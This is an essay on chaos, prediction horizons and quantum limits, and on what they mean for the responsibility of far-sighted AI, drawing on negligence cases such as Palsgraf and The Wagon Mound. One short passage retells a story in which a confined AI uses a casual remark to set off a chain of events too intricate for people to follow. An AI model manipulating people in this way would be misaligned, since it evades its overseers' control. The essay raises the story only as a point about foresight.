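# Limits on prediction in chaotic and social systems, and what they mean for the responsibility of far-sighted AI

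## The worry about responsibility that grows with foresight

Some systems are hard to predict however carefully people observe them. The standard example is the atmosphere, whose motion is chaotic. Small differences in its starting state grow exponentially on average, so two nearly identical mornings can lead to quite different weather a few weeks later. Societies are also hard to predict because people react to forecasts about themselves and make choices and inventions that nobody worked out in advance. These limits bear on responsibility because law and ordinary morality excuse people for harms they could not have foreseen. An artificial intelligence (AI) that saw much further ahead than people do would lose much of that excuse.

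### The argument in premises

The worry is a short argument:

1. An agent answers for the harms that it could foresee and could avoid.
2. The foresight of AI systems keeps growing.
3. So the harms for which an AI answers have no bound.

Limiting responsibility to harms an agent "could avoid" narrows the conclusion less than one might expect. If an agent could foresee that a remark it is about to make will contribute, through a hundred intermediate events, to a death in ten years, it could almost always make a different remark. The argument also assumes that the effects of an act continue indefinitely, so there is always more to foresee. Few people would dispute this assumption.

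"Answers for" can mean several things, from paying damages to having had a duty to think about the harm beforehand. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) points out that AI systems have no legal personality, so legal liability has to fall on the people who design, make or operate them. The worry is therefore mainly about what an AI should weigh before it acts, and what its makers owe if it weighs badly. Developers already have to take a position on what an AI should weigh. In the constitution for its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic asks Claude to consider, among other things, how probable a harm is and whether Claude would be its proximate cause, and treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that occur through a third party's free actions.

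### Foreseeability and proximate cause

Lawyers start from the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi compared contract, tort and criminal law across several legal traditions and found that every system treats this test as too broad to use alone and uses foreseeability to help narrow it. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable agent in that position could have anticipated that kind of harm. Foreseeability matters even for strict liability, which requires no fault, because the law imposes strict liability on people who create a danger they can recognise and control.

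The best-known American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island R.R. Co.* (1928). Railroad guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package wrapped in newspaper from his arms. It held fireworks, which exploded, and the shock threw down some scales at the far end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo held that the guards had done her no wrong, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone so far away. He wrote that human nature would have to change before the law could demand "prevision so extravagant". Judge Andrews, dissenting, would have let her recover damages. He thought that carelessness wrongs everyone it injures, and that a separate doctrine, proximate cause, limits liability. He wrote that a stone thrown into a pond alters the pond's history forever, and that "only omniscience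 can say" how much. In his view, courts stop tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience, public policy and rough justice, which he called "practical politics".

*Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961) is known as *The Wagon Mound*, after the ship whose crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour in 1951. The oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where men were welding. Two days later molten metal ignited some cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, so on appeal the Privy Council held that they did not have to pay for the fire. It rejected an older rule that made a careless person liable for every "direct" consequence, foreseeable or not. It added that it would be equally wrong for a person to escape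 liability for harm, however indirect, if he could reasonably have foreseen the events that led to it.

The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and the court heard different evidence. In the first case, the wharf's owners had reason not to argue that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, because their own manager had let the welding resume. If the engineers should have foreseen it, perhaps he should have too, and in New South Wales at that time a claimant's own negligence defeated the whole claim. The shipowners did not have this problem. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, the Privy Council concluded that an alert chief engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire and could have stopped the spill with no disadvantage to himself. This time the charterers had to pay. The spill and the fire were the same in both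 cases, but the outcomes differed because the court reached different conclusions about what the crew could have foreseen.

That is why foreseeability limits human responsibility only while foresight is short. The test makes people responsible for the dangers a reasonable person in their position would foresee, so its limit isn't fixed, and for human beings it is usually narrow because nobody sees far. Cardozo conceded this in his remark about human nature. By his reasoning, an agent with the extravagant foresight he thought no one could have would owe duties to many more people.

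Under the Hand formula, which American courts use in negligence cases, a person is negligent for failing to take a precaution if P × L > B, where P is the probability of a harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of preventing it. Suppose 100,000 similar acts each carry a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million loss, and a precaution costs $10 per act. The expected loss is $1 per act, so nobody has to take the precaution. Now suppose a better forecaster can tell that 99,999 of the acts are harmless and that the other has a one-in-ten chance of causing the loss. The average risk is the same, but the expected loss from that one act is $100,000, so the forecaster clearly has a duty to take the $10 precaution. Better foresight therefore relieves an agent of some worries, but it also makes it cheap to prevent harms that were previously too diffuse to be worth preventing.

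Not everyone accepts that foresight sets the boundary of responsibility. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes the American legal realists' view that a finding of proximate cause is a moral judgment about who should pay, presented as a finding about causes. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, gives the rule in the newest Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, that an actor is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Such limits might hold however far an agent could see, which is one reason to examine the first premise separately later.

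Most legal writing on AI and foreseeability deals with the reverse problem, in which people cannot foresee what an AI will do. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that ordinary users should not have to anticipate harmful AI behaviour and that developers should make it foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* goes further by proposing to relax the standard for people harmed by opaque systems. But Rane's account of foreseeability also applies to what an AI can foresee. Rane describes foreseeability as an expectation that people mentally simulate the chain of effects from their actions, including how others will react. An AI may eventually run that simulation much better than its makers can.

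### Laplace's intelligence, and the reply

The picture of foresight behind the second premise dates to 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A philosophical essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could analyse all this data. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as present to it as the past. He thought human choices also follow from earlier states of the world, because even "the freest will" needs a motive to act.

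Laplace thought that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this intelligence but could keep moving closer to it. His example was the comet that had terrified Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley recognised that it returned regularly and predicted that it would next appear around the turn of 1759, and Alexis Clairaut then refined the date by calculating the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Laplace argued that a molecule of air follows a path just as definite as a comet's, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance. If that is right, every gain in data and intelligence removes some ignorance, and nothing obvious stops the process. The worry therefore arises even if an AI never reaches Laplace's intelligence, as long as it keeps getting closer.

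Stories about very advanced AI often assume that it can foresee the distant effects of small actions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) recounts one in which a confined AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow. An AI that could do this deliberately would be responsible for much of what followed from even its casual remarks.

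The natural reply is that no AI could have such foresight. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that exact knowledge of the present might allow exact prediction, but that in a chaotic system approximate knowledge, which is all anyone can have, does not allow even approximate prediction for long. They conclude that some forecasts are out of reach even for a mind of arbitrarily high ability. Social systems add two more limits. Some predictions are reflexive, meaning that announcing or using them changes the outcome they are about, so they can undermine themselves. Many causal chains also pass through people who have not yet decided what to do. Together, these three limits are supposed to cap foresight, and so bound an AI's responsibility in practice even if premise 1 is true.

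The reply has a gap, because an AI with limited foresight might still foresee a lot. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could predict but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. A similar doubt applies to responsibility, because people are liable for much that they could not have predicted in detail. How well the reply works depends on what kind of forecast fails, and why.

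### Kinds of forecast

The prediction horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast of a quantity does no better than that quantity's long-run statistics. For weather, those statistics are the climatology of the place and season. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, applied a definition of this kind to a year of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They found a horizon of 16 to 23 days for conditions at a particular place and moment, and a considerably longer one for averages over larger areas and longer periods. Because the horizon depends on what is being forecast, there is no single horizon for the weather, let alone for the future in general.

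The horizon also depends on the kind of forecast. A forecast of a single outcome gives one value, such as 22 degrees at noon on the 14th. Far enough ahead, such a forecast is less accurate than quoting the seasonal average every day. By then the forecast and the actual temperature are in effect two independent draws from the climatology, so the average squared error is twice the climatological variance. The seasonal average has half that error.

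A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as a 30% chance of frost. As the information behind it runs out, a well-made forecast returns to the climatological odds and does no harm. It can also be useful at lead times where a single best guess is no longer worth acting on, which is why Buizza and Leutbecher based their horizon on probabilities.

Responsibility requires a conditional forecast, which compares what will happen if I do something with what will happen if I don't. Someone can be good at conditional forecasting and bad at ordinary forecasting, or the reverse. A meteorologist may predict a storm well and have no idea how one extra flight would alter it. A doctor cannot say whether a particular smoker will develop lung cancer, but knows that smoking makes it much more likely. An agent choosing between acts is closer to the doctor's position, and courts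 have required only the doctor's kind of knowledge. In the second *Wagon Mound* case, it was enough that the chief engineer should have seen that letting the oil run created a real risk of fire, and he did not have to predict that a fire would happen.

### Kinds of limit

Forecasts fail for different reasons, and some of those reasons will last longer than others. Mathematical limits follow from the equations or the logic of the problem, so they apply to any machine that makes the forecast. For example, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that in some flows, reducing the starting error may not extend the range of prediction at all.

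Prediction has physical limits because the laws of nature prevent anyone from measuring or isolating a system perfectly. Heninger (2023) illustrates this with pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. A better camera cannot help much when the initial error is already that small.

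With a computational limit, the data may be enough to determine the answer, but the calculation needs more time or computer memory than anyone has. Predicting a person's behavior by simulating their brain could run into this limit. If single neurons behave chaotically, as Heninger and Johnson think some do, a simplified model of each neuron may not be accurate enough, and the simulation might have to include proteins or even atoms.

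Other limits are practical, such as sparse instruments, crude models or missing records, and these do shrink over time. The Madden–Julian Oscillation is a slow pulse of cloud and rain that travels around the tropics. From 2004, the range at which the European centre could usefully predict it grew by about a day a year, reaching around 27 days in 2013, according to work that Buizza and Leutbecher review.

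Answering the worry requires a limit on prediction that will remain as AI improves. Practical limits only postpone the problem, and faster hardware or better methods may overcome computational ones. Mathematical and physical limits are better candidates, but they must apply to the quantities relevant to harm and take effect soon enough to matter. If prediction became impossible only beyond ten thousand years, an AI would still be responsible for ten thousand years of consequences. How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted depends on how fast errors grow, which mathematicians measure with the Lyapunov exponent.

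## Sensitivity to initial conditions and what better measurement buys

### Lorenz's discovery

In 1961 Edward Lorenz was running a simplified model of the weather on a small computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To see part of a run again, he restarted the program from the middle, using rounded figures from a printout. The second run matched the first for a while, then drifted away until the two were no more alike than any two days of weather. He started the program once more and the same thing happened. Lorenz later told the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel that at this point he "became rather excited," according to *The coyote who found chaos* (2026).

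Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in a much smaller system, a layer of fluid with a heat source beneath it:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)
dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constant r is the strength of the heating, while σ and b depend on the fluid and the shape of the circulation. The equations contain no randomness, but with σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, the fluid circulated in one direction for a while, then kept reversing at irregular intervals without settling into a cycle.

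Lorenz also gave a general reason to expect small differences to grow. A system whose variables stay within fixed bounds must eventually return very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, the system would nearly repeat its history from then on. So if such a system keeps varying and never repeats itself, small differences must grow, apart from some special cases that Lorenz thought unlikely in real fluids.

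To study the growth, he compared successive peaks of Z and noticed that the height of each peak almost exactly determined the height of the next. He then idealised this relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If a number M is below one half, the next number is 2M, and if it is above one half, the next number is 2 − 2M. A small error doubles at every step. Starting from 0.1 and from 0.101, the rule gives 0.4 and 0.144 after eight steps.

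The atmosphere does not seem to repeat itself either. Lorenz concluded that nobody could predict its sufficiently distant future by any method without knowing its present state exactly. His results did not show how distant that was, and he wrote that it might be "a few days or a few centuries". He did not yet call the phenomenon chaos. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, the paper excited nobody when it came out.

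### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon

To define the Lyapunov exponent, written λ, take two states of a system a tiny distance δ₀ apart, let both evolve, and write δ(t) for the distance between them after a time t. Then

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀).

The limit δ₀→0 keeps the distance tiny throughout; otherwise, growth would stop once the two states were as far apart as the system allows. The limit t→∞ averages over periods of faster and slower growth. A system with many variables has many exponents, one for each independent direction of error, but the largest soon dominates. The system is chaotic if this exponent is positive and the system stays within bounds, while errors die away if it is negative.

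The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). The error-doubling time is shorter, about 0.69/λ.

The horizon follows in two lines. While an error is small, it grows on average as δe^(λT), where δ is the first error and T is the time since the forecast began. The forecast stops being good enough when this reaches the largest error that its user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) = Δ and taking logarithms gives

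T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, T is the prediction horizon, because after time T the forecast is no better than the long-run statistics. A user who needs a more accurate forecast would choose a smaller Δ and get a shorter T.

Suppose that errors double every two days and that the initial error is 1/128 of the largest tolerable error. Since 128 is 2⁷, the error reaches that limit after seven doublings, so the prediction horizon is 14 days. Halving the initial error would extend the horizon by two days.

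| First error | Doublings available | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1/128 of the tolerated error | 7 | 14 days |
| A thousand times smaller | about 17 | about 34 days |
| A million times smaller | about 27 | about 54 days |
| A billion times smaller | about 37 | about 74 days |

Each thousandfold reduction in measurement error extends the forecast by the same 20 days, however accurate the measurements already are. If forecasters reduce the error by averaging independent readings, it shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings, so a thousandfold reduction requires a million times as many.

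Counting information leads to the same result. Measuring a quantity to one part in 128 yields seven binary digits, or bits. Each time the error doubles, the last reliable digit becomes unreliable, so after seven doublings none of the measured digits is reliable. Lorenz's idealised rule shows this because it doubles a number, which in binary moves every digit one place to the left. (Above one half, the rule also swaps the zeros and ones, which loses no information.) A later digit therefore eventually reaches the front, where it determines whether the number is above or below one half, and reasoning cannot supply that digit if nobody measured it.

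The formula assumes that the forecaster's equations are perfect and that very small errors grow at the same rate as larger ones. A flawed model adds new errors at every step, so forecasters can often extend their practical horizon by improving the model, without measuring anything more precisely. In some flows, very small errors grow faster than larger ones, which can keep the horizon finite however small the initial error is.

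### Pinball, black holes and planets

The fivefold growth in Heninger's pinball example comes from geometry. The table has three round disks with a radius R of 2 cm, at least L = 5 cm apart, and the ball moves between them at constant speed without friction. Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance db. The ball then hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the direction the surface faces differs by an angle dθ of at least db/R. Bouncing doubles this angle, so the actual and expected paths separate at an angle of 2dθ. After another 5 cm they are at least 2L × db/R apart, which is five times the original error.

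At that rate, a camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would allow useful predictions for about six bounces. A camera ten thousand times more accurate, able to locate the ball to within an atom's width, would add only about six more.

Three bodies that attract one another by gravity can also move chaotically. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 sets of three equal masses that start at rest. They ran each simulation until one body escaped, then ran it backwards. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so a run that fails to return to its starting point has lost the true path. At roughly the precision computers normally use, about half the runs failed to return. More precision helped, but on the curve Boekholt and colleagues fitted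 to their results, halving the share of failures takes about ten more decimal digits.

Boekholt and colleagues then applied the curve to trios of black holes, each with a million times the mass of the Sun, about three light years apart and with no overall rotation. In up to 5% of these trios, an error of one Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ m, would be enough to spoil the prediction. Many physicists doubt that shorter distances have any physical meaning, and the team calls these trios fundamentally unpredictable. By the same estimate, someone who could measure that finely could predict at least 95% of the trios until one black hole escapes.

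Even measurements too fine for anyone to make would extend the forecast horizon of a chaotic system by relatively little. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) reports a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1681 for one three-body system, in the paper's units of time. If the initial error is one ten-billionth of the system's size, the horizon is about 137 units. If the system is as wide as the Milky Way and the initial error is one Planck length, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵⁶ of the system's size, the horizon is about 764 units. The second measurement is almost 46 orders of magnitude more precise, but the forecast reaches less than six times as far.

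The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but on a far longer timescale. Their Lyapunov time is about five million years, so a tenfold improvement in the measurements adds about 11.5 million years to the forecast. The most precise calculations of the orbits are reliable for a few tens of millions of years at most. To look further ahead, astronomers run many simulations from slightly different starting points. Laskar and Gastineau (2009), in *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, ran 2,501 simulations over billions of years, each from a starting point consistent with what astronomers know about the solar system today. In 25 of them, or 1%, the solar system became severely disrupted, usually because Jupiter's gravity had stretched Mercury's orbit.

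The disrupted runs differed greatly. Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy* describes one in which Mercury hits Venus in about 1.76 billion years and another in which Mars passes within 800 km of Earth in about 3.34 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then made 201 further runs with tiny changes, starting shortly before the near miss. According to IMCCE, the Paris institute where Laskar works, Mars left the solar system in five of them. The rest ended in collisions within 100 million years, including 29 between Mars and Earth and 18 between Venus and Earth. No one can tell which of these futures will happen, but the runs do give rough odds of a disaster.

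The length of a Lyapunov time varies much more across these systems than the number of Lyapunov times over which they can be predicted. Twelve bounces of the pinball span about 19 Lyapunov times, and the galaxy-sized trio can be predicted for about 128 if the initial error is one Planck length. But a Lyapunov time is a fraction of a second for the pinball and five million years for the planets. There is therefore no single limit on how far ahead a forecaster can predict. The same forecaster may be unable to say where a ball will be in two seconds but able to give the date of an eclipse a thousand years from now.

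### The argument that chaos binds any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue from these facts that some forecasts are out of reach for any mind, even a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, if it is bound by the laws of physics. It would always start with some error because its instruments would have finite precision, its calculations would involve rounding, and outside forces it had left out would disturb the system. It could trust its theories only under conditions where they had been tested. It could reduce many of these errors, extending its forecasts only logarithmically, but heat and quantum effects would still add noise that chaos would amplify. Heninger thinks a superintelligence with better cameras might predict a pinball's motion better than people can after eight bounces, but would fail after twelve, as they do.

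Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists chaos among the limits on very powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He writes that such AI "could predict only marginally further ahead in a chaotic system" than today's people and computers. He gives the three-body problem as an example and says he means the general case. He reasons that because small errors compound, an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little, and measurement errors may reduce even that gain.

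The formula supports the claim that returns are logarithmic, but "marginally" does not always describe the gain. In the example above, measuring a thousand times more precisely lengthened the forecast from 14 days to 34, which would matter to a farmer or a navy. How much an AI gains depends on the Lyapunov time and on how far current methods are from the physical limit. In a system that people measure badly or model crudely, an AI could improve forecasts a lot before it approached that limit.

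Heninger and Johnson also conclude more broadly that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because agents can do well in ways that don't depend on long forecasts. AI Impacts, which published their work, acknowledges elsewhere that chaos doesn't necessarily reduce the skill needed to perform as well as possible, since good rules of thumb are hard to work out. Critics go further, arguing that chaos wouldn't much hinder an AI that could act on the system as well as observe it.

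### When quantum uncertainty becomes visible

Even if forecasters could remove every other source of error, quantum mechanics would still set a minimum error. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more definite an object's position is, the less definite its momentum must be. For a ball heading toward a collision, a more definite starting position therefore means a less definite momentum, which adds uncertainty about where the ball will be when it arrives. The error at the first collision is smallest at the best compromise between uncertainty in starting position and uncertainty in momentum.

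Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the minimum quantum uncertainty in position for several kinds of colliding objects. For a billiard ball that travels a metre between collisions at a metre per second, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, much smaller than an atomic nucleus. Each collision multiplies this uncertainty by about 70. After eight collisions it is as large as the ball, and quantum mechanics no longer determines which ball will be hit next. Bumper cars take 25 collisions to reach that point, because they are heavier and wider and their collisions amplify errors less. In air and water, quantum uncertainty is too large before the first collision for the calculation to apply.

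In his pinball argument, Heninger takes the width of an atom as the limit of precision in principle, but for an object as heavy as a billiard ball this quantum minimum is about two million times smaller. If someone could place a pinball that precisely, Heninger's growth rate would give about 21 bounces before the prediction failed, instead of 12. Vibrating atoms in the ball and the disks would make such precision unattainable in practice. His conclusion still holds because errors grow exponentially, so a limit two million times finer adds only about nine bounces.

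Albrecht and Phillips also argue that every practical use of probability ultimately relies on quantum randomness, and they use the coin flip as an example. The nerve signals that trigger a flip vary in timing by about a millisecond. This variation may come from tiny channels in nerve cells that open and close at random as the surrounding water molecules jostle them, and the motion of those molecules is quantum noise. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that the timing error changes a coin's total rotation by about half a turn, enough to swap heads and tails. But with their numbers, the coin would be spinning more than 600 times a second. An ordinary tossed coin turns a few dozen times a second, so a millisecond changes its rotation by only a few hundredths of a turn. They present the estimate as a plausibility argument, and it is a weak one for coins, though their calculations for billiards do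 not depend on it.

Saturn's moon Hyperion is a larger example. It is about 410 km long and shaped roughly like a potato, and Saturn's uneven pull makes it tumble chaotically, with a Lyapunov time of about 42 days. Zurek, in *Decoherence, chaos, quantum-classical correspondence, and the algorithmic arrow of time*, estimated how long it would take for the smallest possible uncertainty in its orientation to spread over every direction it could face. His formula has the same form as the horizon formula:

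t = (1/λ) ln(I/ħ).

Here I is the moon's action, a quantity that combines its energy and the timescale of its motion, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The ratio I/ħ is about 10⁷⁷. In *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical*, Zurek multiplies 42 days by the natural logarithm of this ratio and gets about 20 years. The physicist Michael Berry used a longer Lyapunov time of about 100 days and got 37 years, an estimate that appears in *Born's rule yields classical states and classical mechanics* (2019). For the planets, Zurek got roughly 700 million years. Even if Planck's constant were a thousand times smaller, Zurek's figure for Hyperion would increase by less than a year.

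Zurek's estimate led to a dispute about why Hyperion looks like an ordinary object. Taken literally, the calculation puts the moon in a superposition, a quantum state that combines many orientations at once. Zurek argued that sunlight and other surroundings constantly interact with the moon and destroy the superposition, a process called decoherence. Wiebe and Ballentine, in *The Quantum Mechanics of Hyperion*, denied that decoherence is needed. They simulated a similar moon and compared the probabilities from quantum mechanics with those from classical mechanics. For an object of Hyperion's size, the two gave almost the same average rotation, even with no surroundings. Schlosshauer, in *Classicality, the ensemble interpretation, and decoherence*, replied that the two sides were answering different questions. Wiebe and Ballentine assume that a quantum state only describes the statistics of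 many similar systems, so in their view there is no superposition that needs explaining.

The dispute does not change how far ahead Hyperion's orientation can be predicted. Wiebe and Ballentine accept that the uncertainty spreads over the whole range of orientations within about 20 years. They show that ordinary mechanics is good enough to calculate the resulting probabilities, but neither side offers a way to know which direction Hyperion will face.

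### Where small errors stop growing

For a quantum or atomic error to make an everyday event unpredictable, something has to amplify it at every scale in between. If one stage damps errors faster than the others amplify them, the disturbance dies out there. Lorenz's model of a heated fluid can amplify or damp a disturbance, depending on the heating parameter r. Above r = 24.74, a slight disturbance to steady circulation grows, and his chaotic run used r = 28. A little below 24.74, steady circulation recovers from any sufficiently small disturbance. Engineers deliberately build damping into digital computers, whose circuits keep resetting each signal to a clean one or zero so that the jitter of their atoms does not normally affect the result.

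Even the three-body problem is only partly chaotic. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023) describes three-body systems that keep switching between chaotic and regular motion. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) magnifies a map of starting positions until neighbouring points are less than a Planck length apart, and still finds regular regions mixed with chaotic ones. A microscopic disturbance can change the large-scale outcome in a chaotic region but not in a regular one.

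Predictability can also differ between two quantities in the same system. Zurek notes that chaos makes a planet's position along its orbit unpredictable, while its average distance from the Sun probably stays much the same. An astronomer can't say where the Earth will be in its orbit on a date 200 million years from now, but can be fairly confident that it will be about as far from the Sun as it is today. Similarly, Heninger observes that professional pinball players score mostly by catching the ball and sending it up particular ramps, away from the parts of the table where it moves chaotically.

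The argument from chaos has to be made separately for each system and each quantity someone wants to predict. Heninger and Johnson recognise this for the brain when they ask whether some non-chaotic level between atoms and behaviour prevents small atomic differences from affecting behaviour.

A slight change in an AI's behaviour has no lasting effect in a system that damps small differences, so there is no distant harm to foresee. In a chaotic system, which amplifies small differences, the same change may well lead to a death years later, and may equally prevent one, but no forecaster could tell which. Neither point applies to acts large enough to shift the odds of harm in a way an agent can recognise, such as the oil spill in the *Wagon Mound* cases.

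## Horizons that no improvement in measurement can extend

### Lorenz's 1969 paper

In ordinary chaos, halving the initial error always extends the forecast by one error-doubling time. In a 1972 talk, *The butterfly effect*, Lorenz estimated this time at about three days for the larger features of the weather. He had already published a reason to think forecasters could not keep gaining three days with each halving.

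Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, considered fluids that move on many scales at once. The atmosphere, for example, has pressure systems thousands of kilometres wide, clouds a few kilometres wide and gusts of a few metres. He proposed that in some of these fluids, two states that differ by a small error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Although the equations contain no randomness, an observer could not distinguish such a fluid from one that moves partly at random.

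This happens because small eddies change faster than large ones. A cloud may form and disappear within an hour, while a storm system lasts for days. An error in the small eddies quickly spoils the forecast of those eddies, then spreads to larger and larger ones. Measuring finer detail confines the initial error to smaller eddies, but the error spreads from them faster. Each refinement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the extensions add up to a finite total.

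To test the idea, Lorenz derived an equation for the average error at each scale and solved it numerically for a flow with roughly the size and energy of the atmosphere. He found that motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable about an hour ahead, motions the size of a weather system a few days ahead, and the largest motions a few weeks ahead. These limits appeared only if the flow's energy did not fall off too quickly toward small scales.

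Palmer, Döring and Seregin, in *The real butterfly effect* (2014), argue from historical evidence that by "the butterfly effect" Lorenz meant this absolute barrier rather than the ordinary sensitivity of his 1963 equations. The barrier is now usually called the real butterfly effect, after their title. The difference matters for an AI's foresight because the real butterfly effect would stop its forecasts at a fixed range, however much it spent on instruments.

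### Adding up the turnover times

The meteorologist Douglas Lilly gave a short argument for the limit. An eddy's turnover time is roughly its size ℓ divided by the speed u of the air in it. In three-dimensional turbulence, large eddies break up into smaller ones. Eddies of each size pass on about u² of energy per unit mass in each turnover time, so energy flows to smaller eddies at a rate of about u³/ℓ. In a steady flow this rate is the same at every size, so u is proportional to ℓ^(1/3) and the turnover time ℓ/u is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). An eddy half as large therefore has a turnover time 2^(−2/3), or about 63%, as long.

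Suppose that an error takes one turnover time to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies turn over in a time T₀, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies spoils the forecast of the largest after

T = T₀(1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + …) = T₀/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 T₀.

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. For a flow whose largest eddies are 1,000 km across, the horizon depends on the size of the eddies in which the error starts:

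| Error starts in eddies of | Halvings below 1,000 km | Horizon for the largest eddies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 0 | 1.00 T₀ |
| 250 km | 2 | 2.03 T₀ |
| 31 km | 5 | 2.53 T₀ |
| 4 km | 8 | 2.66 T₀ |
| 1 m | 20 | 2.70 T₀ |

If the largest eddies take a day to turn over, observing eddies down to one metre instead of 31 km adds about four hours to the forecast. The figure of 2.7 is correct only if each step takes exactly one turnover time. If each step took two, the horizon would double but still be finite.

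### A growth rate that rises as errors shrink

The same limit follows from the speed at which errors grow. The Lyapunov exponent describes only infinitely small errors, so physicists use a finite-size Lyapunov exponent, λ(δ), for errors of size δ. They measure the average time such an error takes to grow by some factor, such as two, and divide the natural logarithm of the factor by that time. In a simple chaotic system, λ(δ) is the same for all small errors, but in a flow with many scales it rises as δ gets smaller.

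Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, worked out what follows if the rise is a power law, λ(δ) = Aδ^(−a), with A and a positive. The error then grows according to

dδ/dt = λ(δ)δ = Aδ^(1−a).

Integrating from the first error δ₀ to the largest tolerable error Δ gives the horizon:

T = (Δ^a − δ₀^a)/(aA).

As the initial error δ₀ goes to zero, the prediction horizon T approaches the finite limit Δ^a/(aA). In ordinary chaos, where a = 0, the formula for T contains a logarithm instead, and T grows without limit.

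Brisch and Kantz built a chaotic system that behaves this way by coupling five levels, each ten times larger than the one below and half as fast. To look for the same pattern in weather forecasting, they used software to read points off a published graph of error growth in the United States' global forecast model. With Δ set to 1, they fitted a = 0.63 and A = 0.1 per day, which gives a limit of 1/0.063, or about 16 days. By the same formula, an initial error of 10% of the maximum gives a horizon of 12.2 days, 1% gives 15.0 days and 0.1% gives 15.7 days.

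The fit is rough evidence. It uses one model's winds outside the tropics, and it implies an absolute limit only if the growth rate keeps rising as errors shrink to sizes far too small to appear on the graph. If the rate stopped rising at an error of 1%, smaller errors would grow exponentially at a constant rate, as in ordinary chaos, and each further thousandfold reduction in the initial error would extend the forecast by almost four days.

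In *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*, Budanur and Kantz (2022) found a similar rise when they used the standard equations of fluid motion to simulate the same flow on coarser and finer grids. Halving the grid spacing increased the growth rate of very small errors by about 25%, until the grid resolved the smallest eddies in the flow. They calculated that past some point a finer grid would shorten the forecast. The calculation assumes that errors grow at their fastest rate until the forecast fails. In fact, growth slows as errors reach larger eddies, so the calculation probably overstates this effect.

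*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) uses the finite-size exponent to connect this growth law with Lilly's argument. In three-dimensional turbulence, the theory predicts λ(δ) ≈ ε/δ², where δ is an error in velocity and ε is the rate at which energy flows down to smaller eddies. Halving the error therefore quadruples λ. This is the power law with a = 2, and like Lilly's sum, it gives a horizon for the largest eddies of roughly their turnover time. Valadão and colleagues confirmed this scaling in a shell model, a simplified set of equations that keeps one velocity for each range of eddy sizes and ignores the eddies' positions.

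### Flows without the limit

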